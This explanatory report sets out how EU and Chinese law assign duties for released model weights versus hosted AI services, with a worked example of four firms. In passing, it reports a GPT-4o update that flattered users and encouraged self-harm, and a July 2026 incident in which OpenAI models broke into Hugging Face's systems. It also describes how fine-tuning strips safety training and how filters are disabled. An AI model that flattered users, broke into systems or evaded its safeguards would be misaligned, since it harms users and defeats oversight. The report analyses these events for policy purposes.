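# Which legal duties attach to released AI model weights and which to hosted AI services

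## Weights, hosted services and what each actor can control

An AI developer can offer a model to the public in two main ways. It can provide a hosted service, running the model on its own computers and letting people use it through an app, a website or a programming interface. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download them and run the model without the developer. Some developers do both with the same model.

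Laws on AI, personal data and product liability place duties on the people who make, supply and use AI models. The European Union's AI Act includes duties to document models, test the most capable ones, report serious incidents and mark AI-generated output. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over data about them. A developer can perform some of these duties once, before anyone uses the model. Others make sense only for someone who still has access to the model afterwards and can, for example, read what a user typed or replace a faulty version. Who has that access depends mostly on where the model runs.

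### What running a model takes

A language model is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. The model's architecture fixes the order of the operations, and training sets the weights. To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of suitable chips, along with software that carries out the operations. The software turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process, called inference, normally leaves the weights unchanged.

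A file of weights holds no record of who used the model or what they asked. Separate software around the model writes any such records, and it also runs account checks and most content filters.

Weight files can be large. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At its original precision of two bytes per weight, the model takes up 810 gigabytes and needs at least eleven Nvidia H100 chips, which cost roughly $25,000 each. Halving the precision reduces that to eight chips. Some small models run on a personal computer, but the largest models are getting larger. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a model whose weights would take up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight.

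Few people own such hardware, so there are three common ways to run a downloadable model. An organisation can use its own machines. It can rent machines from a cloud company and install the model there itself. Or it can pay a managed host, which runs the model and sells access to it. In the last case the weights are public and yet the customer is using a hosted service, much as if the model were secret. This is a common arrangement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosted models, had open weights. (OpenRouter carries only part of the market, and it misses people who run models privately.)

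### The range of release options

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of seven levels of access. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next level is hosted access through one application, as with the image generator Midjourney. An API, which lets other software send requests to a hosted model and receive its answers, gives more access because customers can build their own products on it. Some companies also offer fine-tuning through their API, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples. The customer supplies the examples, the company adjusts a version of the model on its own machines, and the customer uses that version without holding the weights.

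The next level is downloadable weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. The last two levels add the training data and code, the first with restrictions on use and the second without.

The step from API access to downloadable weights matters most for legal duties. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary there, since a developer can update filters, cut off access, monitor usage or shut the system down before that step but has none of these options afterward for copies other people hold. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back.

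Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can use fine-tuning APIs to override the safeguards of hosted models. Hosting therefore doesn't guarantee that a company's controls work, but the company still holds the altered version and can delete it.

A developer can also move from restricted access to published weights in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. The company then widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote their framework, so this is the company's account of its own release, but the order of the steps shows how a developer can learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model.

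This applies to strong models too. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind the best proprietary ones. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that the best proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, lagged by 177 days.

### Open-weight and open source

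*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code so that others can replicate and study them. People often call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong.

The stricter test comes from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to release the parameters, the software that prepared the data and trained the model, and all the training data they can legally share, and to describe in detail any data they cannot share. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo and Google's T5 were among those that passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. Mozilla examined sixteen notable current open releases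 and found that none supplied the information about data that the definition requires.

In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the Open Source Initiative noted that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence it has approved, but that this does not make them open-source AI. The AI Act's open-source exemptions depend on the Act's own test for free and open-source licences, whatever the developer calls the model.

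In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that a single scale from closed to open hides too much, because weights, data, code and documentation can each be open or closed separately. This seems right, and it helps in sorting legal duties. Publishing the training data changes what outsiders can find out about a model, which bears on documentation, but it doesn't change who can switch the model off. Publishing the weights alone does.

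### Who can do what

Most of the duties that continue after release depend on six technical powers. The table shows who has each one. "The host" means whoever runs the model as a service, which may be the developer or another company.

| Power | In a hosted service | Once someone has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| See prompts and outputs | The host | Whoever runs the copy |
| Filter prompts and outputs | The host | Whoever runs the copy, who can also remove the filters |
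| Suspend a user | The host | Whoever runs the copy, for its own users only |
| Keep logs | The host | Whoever runs the copy |
| Correct the model for everyone | The host, for all its customers | Nobody |
| Withdraw the model | The host, by switching it off | Nobody |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives a similar list of what a hosting developer can do, and adds that a download removes each power "with respect to that copy". A developer that publishes weights and also runs an API therefore keeps all of these powers over its API.

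When a developer releases model weights, the operator of each copy, rather than the developer, can see, filter and log its use and suspend access. A company that serves downloaded weights to paying customers can monitor its traffic about as well as the original developer could monitor its own. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* made this point about hosts that run inference on their platforms. A repository such as Hugging Face is also called a host, but when it only stores files for download, it sees no prompts. It can delete a file or refuse to list it.

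Operators differ in whether they want to use these powers. Developers sometimes publish filters alongside their weights, but anyone who holds the model can trivially disable them, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Safety training is in the weights themselves, so a downloaded model will still refuse many harmful requests. But fine-tuning can undo this training, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for that purpose. A private operator may also have good reasons to keep its use of a model private. Bengio and colleagues list the ability to process sensitive data without sending it to anyone else as a benefit of open weights.

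A host sees the requests that reach its servers but usually doesn't see what customers do with the answers. Tse and colleagues accept that proprietary providers have a narrow view of downstream use.

Nobody can fully correct or withdraw a model once its weights have been downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which fixed the problem for everyone who used the service. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a better version, but each operator would decide whether to install it. If Hugging Face removed the files, casual users would have trouble finding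 them, but existing copies would still work.

A licence for released weights can forbid a use, but it gives the developer a legal claim rather than a technical way to stop that use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited.

### The principle that responsibility follows control

Many writers start from the idea that responsibility for harm should fall on whoever controlled the choices that led to it. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source project Drupal, applies this idea to open weights. He says the developer controls training, testing, documentation and the decision to release. The repository controls what it publishes about a model's origin and which security checks it runs on files. The product builder controls which data and tools the system can reach, which actions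 need human approval and what the system logs. Users answer for deliberate misuse. He compares this to cars, where manufacturers certify that the vehicle meets safety standards, drivers need a licence, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving someone who is visibly drunk.

The principle is attractive because it never requires anyone to do the impossible. But it concerns how duties should be assigned, and existing law may assign them differently. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which borrows its scheme from criminology, treats the capacity to control something as a reason to consider giving a party a duty, not as proof that the party has one in law. The AI Act, for instance, assigns duties to defined roles, above all the provider who places a model or system on the market.

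The main difficulty with basing responsibility on who has control at the moment of harm is that a developer can choose to give up control. Under such a rule, a developer that hosts its model must monitor it, correct it and, if necessary, withdraw it. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer do this for other people's copies, so it has fewer duties, even though publishing them made misuse harder to stop. The rule would therefore reward developers for giving up control.

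The natural way to repair the principle is to consider control over time. The developer still controls everything when it decides to publish, so it can fairly answer for how it makes that decision: whether it tested the model, whether it tested what happens after someone removes the safeguards, and whether it tried a limited release first. I think this is the better reading, and it moves the developer's duties to the period before release.

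How far a developer's duties extend after it releases model weights remains unsettled. Another party can fine-tune the weights, combine them with other software and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. If developers had to answer for all of that, few would publish weights, and society would lose benefits such as research by people who could never afford to train a large model. Buytaert would let governments block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. That test doesn't determine who should pay when a permitted release contributes to an ordinary injury years later. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Partnership on AI also warned that when several actors are involved, each may leave the job to another.

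### An example with four actors

In a hypothetical case, Firm A trains a general-purpose model with 6×10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). This is below the 10^25 threshold above which the AI Act presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk". Firm A publishes the weights under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them, including commercially. It also sells API access to the model. Host B downloads the weights and serves the model to paying customers. Clinic C runs the weights on its own machines, and Firm D fine-tunes them.

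Firm A can read the prompts of its own API customers but not those of Host B's customers, which Host B can read. Nobody outside Clinic C can read the clinic's prompts.

Now suppose a researcher discovers that the model gets drug doses for children wrong. Firm A trains a corrected version and puts it behind its API, so every API customer gets the fix with their next request. It also uploads the corrected weights and announces them. Host B can swap the files in an afternoon, and its customers may press it to, but Host B decides whether to do so. Clinic C keeps using the faulty model until someone there hears the news, and Firm A may not know the clinic exists. Firm D has the most work, because it built its version from the old weights and must either repeat its fine-tuning on the new ones or find its own repair. If Firm D has also published its version, it has the same limited control over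 downloaded copies as Firm A.

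## Who becomes responsible when weights are released, hosted or modified

The AI Act assigns duties by role, so the legal question for Firm A, Host B, Clinic C and Firm D is whether each one's conduct makes it a provider of a model, a system, both or neither.

### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. According to *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A file of weights in a repository is therefore a model, and a website where people chat with that model is a system.

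The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a rough test that counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Firm A's model was trained with 6×10^24 FLOP, sixty times the threshold. The Commission allows exceptions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

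Under the model rules, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The Act relaxes some of these duties for free and open-source releases and adds others for models with systemic risk.

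The duties for a system depend on its purpose. A system that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk and must meet many requirements, and a chatbot has to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The Act imposes no duties on most systems, whose share the European Commission estimated at 85% when it was preparing its proposal.

The Commission explains in its answers to common questions that the model rules regulate only the provider, whereas the system rules also cover deployers, importers and distributors. A company that buys licences for its employees to use a model already on the EU market isn't the model's provider and doesn't have to check that it complies.

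Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked, contains the current definitions. A provider is someone who develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. Someone can also become the provider of a system, but not of a model, by "putting it into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU.

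If Clinic C downloads Firm A's weights, adds an interface for its doctors and runs the result under its own name, it has developed a system and put it into service. Although it has never sold any software, the clinic is then both the provider and the deployer of that system, but not the provider of the model.

### Placing a model on the market

Under the EU AI Act, "placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, so a free download can be a commercial supply. The European Commission says that an open-source release "can constitute" placing on the market, which leaves some non-commercial releases outside the rules. The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

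The Commission's guidelines list nine ways to place a general-purpose model on the market. A developer can supply it through a software library, an API, a public repository, a physical copy or a cloud service, or can copy it onto a customer's own machines. It can also build the model into a web chatbot or a mobile app. The ninth way is to use the model internally, in processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others or that affect people's rights in the EU.

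The model duties don't depend on how a developer supplies the model. Firm A would owe a copyright policy and a training summary whether it sold API access, published the weights, or did both. Its reasons for choosing one or the other don't matter either, because a developer that keeps its weights secret to protect its business and one that publishes them to help researchers have both supplied a model.

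The duties for systems are separate from those for models. If Firm A also runs a chatbot on its own model, the model duties apply in addition to the system duties under *Recital 97*. If it only publishes the weights, it has not supplied a system, and the system duties fall on those who build one.

Only the first supply counts as placing on the market, and the European Commission takes a broad view of what counts as the same model. It includes everything the same provider does to the model from the start of the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives the model its general abilities. When Firm A corrects the children's drug doses and uploads new weights, it has to update its documentation, but it hasn't placed a new model on the market.

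This reading can also delay compliance. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission accepts that this later deadline may apply to a model a company releases now under a new name, if it comes from the same pre-training run. By the same logic, a developer that sold API access in early 2025 and published the weights in 2026 may still have the later deadline, because the model was already on the market.

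The rule on internal use is harder to apply. Recital 97 exempts a model that its provider uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Under the recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) raises the issue with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. A company therefore can't assume that a model is outside the Act just because nobody outside the company can use it.

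### Uploaders, repositories, hosts and product builders

If a developer uploads a model to a repository that another company runs, the developer is the provider. The European Commission gives this as one of its examples, and it fits the definition because the repository didn't develop the model and doesn't offer it under its own name. The Act calls those who pass products along distributors, but that role covers only systems, so a repository that stores only weights has no role under the model rules. One that also offers finished applications might be a distributor of those.

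A company that pays a contractor to develop a model and then releases it under its own name is the provider, even though it did not do the training. When many volunteers or institutions build a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the group itself, and the Commission decides case by case. This is a problem for open projects, because a loose collaboration may have nobody able to keep documents up to date or answer letters from the authorities.

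Host B didn't develop the model it serves, and Firm A has already supplied that model in the EU, so Host B isn't its provider. Host B can see and filter the traffic and Firm A can't, but the model duties mostly concern how the model was made, which Host B doesn't know. For example, it couldn't write an accurate summary of Firm A's training data.

If Host B adds a public chat page, its position changes because it then provides a system. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reads the Act more narrowly, excluding simple interfaces to an unmodified model from its category of downstream providers. That is hard to reconcile with *Recital 97*, which gives a user interface as its example of a component that turns a model into a system.

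Read literally, the Act does not transfer the model duties to Host B if it sells the unmodified model under a new brand name. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Host B did not develop the model or have it developed. The Act does have a rule that makes a rebrander the provider, but it applies to high-risk systems, not to models.

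A firm that builds a product on the weights is in a similar position to Host B with its chat page. The Commission treats the developer as provider of the model and the firm as provider of the system, each with its own duties. The firm needs the developer's documentation to meet its duties, so the Act requires developers to supply it.

A developer that doesn't want to supply the EU can still become the provider of a model there. Suppose a developer in the United States gives a model to an American software company, which builds it into a product and sells that product in France. The Commission considers the model placed on the EU market at that point and the developer its provider, even though the developer never dealt with a European customer. The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the exclusion must also cover products that others build with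 the model. If the software company still sells its product in the EU, it becomes the provider of the model.

For published weights, this rule can put the duties on someone who can't perform them. If a licence forbids use in the EU and Clinic C builds the model into a tool anyway, the clinic becomes the model's provider and would have to summarise training data it has never seen. It couldn't rely on the open-source exemption either, because a licence that excludes a whole region doesn't allow free use. The Commission hasn't explained whether a licence clause is a clear enough exclusion when people in Europe can still download the weights. A European business therefore has reason to read the licence before building on a model.

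### When a modifier becomes a provider

If Firm D fine-tunes Firm A's weights, the Act's articles don't settle who is responsible. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the Act doesn't define what kind of change creates a new model, and that the Commission tries to fill this gap in its guidelines.

Under EU product law, a product that someone has changed heavily enough may count as a new product. The European Commission starts from this rule and considers a downstream modifier the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is compute, and a modifier probably becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

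If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold replaces the relative one. The fixed threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold | For Firm D |
|---|---|---|
| The original training compute | A third of that figure | 2×10^24 FLOP |
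| Only that the original has systemic risk | A third of 10^25 FLOP | Does not apply |
| Only that the original has no systemic risk | A third of 10^23 FLOP | About 3.3×10^22 FLOP |

Firm A used 6×10^24 FLOP. If Firm D knows this, it can use up to 2×10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider. If it doesn't know Firm A's figure and can't estimate it, the limit is roughly 3.3×10^22 FLOP, about sixty times lower.

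An Nvidia H100 chip might sustain about 4×10^14 operations per second in training. A thousand such chips would reach the lower threshold in about a day and the higher one in about 58 days. Suppose Firm D runs them for three days and uses 10^23 FLOP. That is under 2% of Firm A's total, so Firm D isn't a provider if it knows the total. If it doesn't know the total, the same modification makes it a provider, because it has used three times the limit that then applies.

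A common way to estimate a language model's training compute is to multiply the number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 70 billion weights and 14 trillion fragments comes to about 6×10^24 FLOP. The Commission lets providers choose their method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Firm D can read the number of weights from the file it downloaded. It might be able to get within 30% if Firm A has published the size of its dataset, but otherwise it would be guessing how much text Firm A used.

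Firm A could solve the problem by publishing its training compute. But if it qualifies for the open-source exemption, it doesn't have to give documentation to the firms that build on its model, so the people most likely to modify downloaded weights are also the most likely to end up with the lower threshold. This seems like a design flaw. An open-weight developer that wants others to build on its model should state its training compute on the download page.

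Oddly, the fixed thresholds can also make the modifier of a less powerful model a provider with less compute, though with fewer duties. If a model took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier who doesn't know the figure becomes a provider at 3.3×10^22 FLOP. If it took slightly more, the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk, and the modifier's limit is a hundred times higher, at 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

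Under recital 109, a modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification. Firm D would document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary would cover only the data it added. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's guide, gives the example of adding new data sources and methods to the original provider's documentation. Firm D would also need a representative if it were outside the EU. This limit fits the principle that responsibility follows control, since Firm D knows what it added and can't know what Firm A did. It also limits the consequences for Firm D of crossing the threshold by accident.

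The modifier's duties are much heavier when the original model has systemic risk. The modified model is then presumed to have it too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for such models. Limiting those duties to the modification would be hard, because testing a modified model means testing all of it.

All of this assumes that Firm D holds the weights rather than using Firm A's fine-tuning API. The Commission says that deciding who made the change may depend on who controls the weights, and it gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. Firm D could therefore become a new provider if it fine-tunes downloaded weights, while the result could be only a further version of Firm A's model if Firm A does the training with the same data.

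### Is compute a good measure of change?

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an authority can check it against records of chip use. Compute also reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data, because adjusting a large model takes more operations per example than adjusting a small one. The European Commission therefore chose a relative threshold. Under a fixed one, fine-tuning on the same data might make someone a provider of a large model but not of a small one.

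But the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and it is a worse proxy for how dangerous a change is. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training needs little computation. By the formula above, training a model with 70 billion weights on ten million fragments of text, enough for thousands of harmful examples, takes about 4×10^18 FLOP. That is nearly 500,000 times less than Firm D's higher threshold and almost 8,000 times less than the lower one, so the one-third rule will miss practically everyone who removes safety training this way.

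Under the guidelines, the one-third compute threshold is only an indicator, and the underlying test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing the safeguards of a very capable model meets that test, however little compute it took. But it also reasons that modifiers above the threshold should become providers because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger changes would affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including low-compute fine-tuning that removes safeguards. For the most capable models, the duty is probably better placed on the original provider, which can test the effects of such fine-tuning before release, whereas an anonymous modifier is unlikely to file any documents.

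Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, also shows how much depends on the counting rules. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the stronger model, so a developer can transfer some of its abilities with a small fraction of that compute. It does count the compute used to generate the training text, including text the developer discards, unless that text is publicly accessible.

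Someone can merge two models of the same design by averaging their weights, which takes roughly 10^11 operations for models of 70 billion weights. Yet the Commission adds up the compute used to train both originals when it considers whether the merged model has systemic risk. If Firm D merged Firm A's model with another that also took 6×10^24 FLOP, the total would be 1.2×10^25 FLOP, above the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission hasn't explained whether the originals' compute also counts towards the one-third test. If it does, a hobbyist could in theory become the provider of a model with systemic risk by merging two models.

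The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion today. It calls the rule forward-looking and says it may change its approach. For now, the modifiers of nearly all fine-tuned models in public repositories have no duties under the model rules.

### Tracing modified models

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, has built a tool called Genmod to help people find out where a model's flaws have spread. A user picks an open-weight model and can see the models it came from and the models others made from it. The CNIL first released Genmod in November 2025 and published a faster version, with an English interface, on August 26, 2026.

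The CNIL is mainly interested in memorisation, where a model's weights retain training data that someone can later recover. If a model has memorised a person's details, models derived from it may have kept them. The tool helps investigators find those models and study how people could exercise their privacy rights against them. Fine-tuning may have weakened or erased the memorised data, so someone would still have to test each model the tool finds.

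The CNIL builds its database from public information about models and datasets on Hugging Face, and can now update it every week. It can therefore trace only models published there, which excludes Clinic C's private copy, and Firm D's version if Firm D keeps it in-house. The public information must also show the connection between models. If Firm D uploads its version under a new name without mentioning Firm A, an investigator would need to compare the weights to link the two models.

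Tracing a modified model reliably requires the modifier to name the original model, which the AI Act mostly doesn't make modifiers do. Only modifiers above the one-third threshold have to document their changes. An easy way to improve tracing would be to ask everyone who publishes modified weights to name the original model, without making them providers. This would take minutes, unlike the training summary and copyright policy required of providers.

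### High-risk systems and Article 25

The one-third rule concerns models. Article 25 is a separate rule for high-risk systems, and it doesn't involve compute. A system can be high-risk because it is a certain kind of regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, design it so that humans can oversee it, and show in a conformity assessment that it meets the requirements.

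Under the current text of *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these cases:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. This means a change that the original conformity assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.
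- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives an example of a changed purpose. A company licenses a general chat system, connects to it through an API, and uses a prepared prompt to turn CVs into a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruiting system, even though it hasn't changed the model. CERRE is a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and some of its members supported the series or gave input.

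Other cases are less clear. CERRE describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. Some people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates, but still rank the candidates by hand. If that counts as changing the system's purpose, thousands of ordinary employers could become providers of high-risk systems without noticing. CERRE also considers an assistant that can use other software and plan its own work, and so might start performing a high-risk task that nobody assigned. Article 25 fits that case badly because no person decided to change the purpose.

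How the original provider describes its system can also determine who is responsible. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A chat company whose system is high-risk on this basis would be the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and its business customers would only be deployers. If the company does consistently exclude high-risk uses, a customer that uses the system to rank applicants takes over the provider's duties. The draft isn't binding, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

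When responsibility moves to a new provider, the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and grant it technical access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that consistently excludes high-risk uses therefore avoids both the provider's duties and the duty to help a new provider.

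Article 25 was written for AI systems, so it fits published weights awkwardly. Suppose Clinic C uses Firm A's weights to build a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. Firm A supplied only a model, so there was no earlier system whose purpose the clinic could change. The clinic is the provider of a new high-risk system that it developed and put into service itself. It would also be the provider if it had repurposed an existing system, but here Firm A isn't an "initial provider" with a duty to help.

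Another paragraph of the article partly fills this gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with a model, tool or component to set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components other than general-purpose AI models are exempt. On its face, this requires Firm A to have a written agreement with every clinic, bank or school that builds a high-risk system on its weights, including those it does not know about.

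An agreement on what Firm A will provide is easy to arrange for a hosted model, because an API customer already has a contract with the firm. For a download, the only document the two sides share is the licence, and the Apache licence doesn't commit Firm A to any help. Firm A might publish standard terms next to the weights that list what it will provide, and a builder could accept them. The Commission's AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms, but the Act doesn't make clear whether accepting published terms would be enough. A cautious hospital or bank may prefer to buy the same model from a host that will sign an agreement, though a host can't explain how Firm A trained it.

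Hosting also has a disadvantage for high-risk systems, because the host can change the model. In CERRE's example, a vendor replaces the model underneath a recruiting system with a newer version, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the original conformity assessment anticipated. A firm that relies on an API should therefore ask for notice of updates and the option to stay on the old version. A firm that runs downloaded weights can keep the same version indefinitely and test a new one before switching, but it may then keep a known fault for longer.

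None of these duties applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 25 follows the same dates, because Article 113 sets them for the whole part of the Act that contains Article 25. So Clinic C has until December 2027 to prepare its recruiting tool. The model duties have already applied since August 2, 2025, and since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

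### China's service-based rules

China's AI rules start from the service rather than the model. The three Chinese AI regulations that Kyrychenko and colleagues reviewed all have "services" in their titles. One covers algorithmic recommendation services, another covers "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter media, and the third is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services.

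China's Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. As issued, they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public there. A provider is whoever offers the service, including through an API. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report the matter.

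Under this wording, publishing weights alone does not trigger the duties. If the four actors were in China, Firm A would owe the duties for its API if it offered the API to the public, but not for the downloadable weights. Host B would owe them once it opened the model to the public, even though it didn't train the model. Clinic C would not owe them for a model used only by its own staff, but might if it offered patients a chatbot. Firm D could publish its fine-tuned version without becoming a provider.

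This is nearly the reverse of the EU's approach to models, under which Firm A owes duties for the download and Host B owes none for serving the unmodified model. The Chinese rule puts the duty to deal with harmful content on someone who can see and filter that content. But it imposes no duties on a developer that publishes a powerful model and runs no service, although that developer knows the most about how it made the model.

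The duty to correct a model also assumes some control over the weights. Host B can retrain or replace the model it downloaded. A company that builds a public chatbot on Firm A's API is also a service provider, but it can't retrain a model that is stored on Firm A's computers. It can filter the model's answers or switch to another supplier, but it has to ask Firm A for anything more.

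## The open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has two open-source exemptions, one for AI systems and one for general-purpose models. People often confuse them because both depend on a "free and open-source" licence, but they remove different duties and have different exceptions. Firm A publishes its weights under the Apache licence. Because a file of weights isn't a system, only the exemption for models can apply to that release.

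### The exemption for systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Article 50 covers systems that talk to people or generate text, images, audio or video, among others.

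These exceptions cover almost every system that has significant duties. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". A chatbot or an image generator falls under Article 50 whatever its licence. The exemption mostly benefits software that would have had few duties anyway, such as a program that sorts photos of warehouse stock. It does lift Article 4's requirement that providers and deployers support AI literacy among their staff.

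The exemption applies to an AI system only if the system itself has an open licence. If Clinic C uses Firm A's open weights to build a tool that sorts invoices but keeps the tool's code private, the exemption doesn't apply. It would apply if the clinic published the whole tool under the Apache licence. It wouldn't cover the clinic's tool for ranking job applicants, even if that were published too, because that system is high-risk.

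The exemption narrowed on December 2, 2026, when two new prohibitions in Article 5 took effect. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke, one concerns systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other concerns child sexual abuse material. Nobody may supply a system intended to generate either. The ban also covers a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material "without requiring significant technical modification" if it lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse.

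A developer who publishes an open-source image generator complete with its interface can't use Article 2(12) to escape the ban. The test is hard to apply to a downloadable system. If a user can switch off the safety filter by deleting a line of code, the developer will struggle to argue that removing it is a significant modification. The developer can't correct misuse in other people's copies, although it can publish a repaired version. Someone who publishes only the weights of an image model hasn't supplied a system, so the ban seems to fall on whoever adds the interface.

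### The exemption for models

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of openly licensed general-purpose models from three of the five main model duties. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* sets them out article by article. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Does an exempt provider owe it? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the training process and test results | No |
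| Give documentation to firms that build the model into their systems | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | No |
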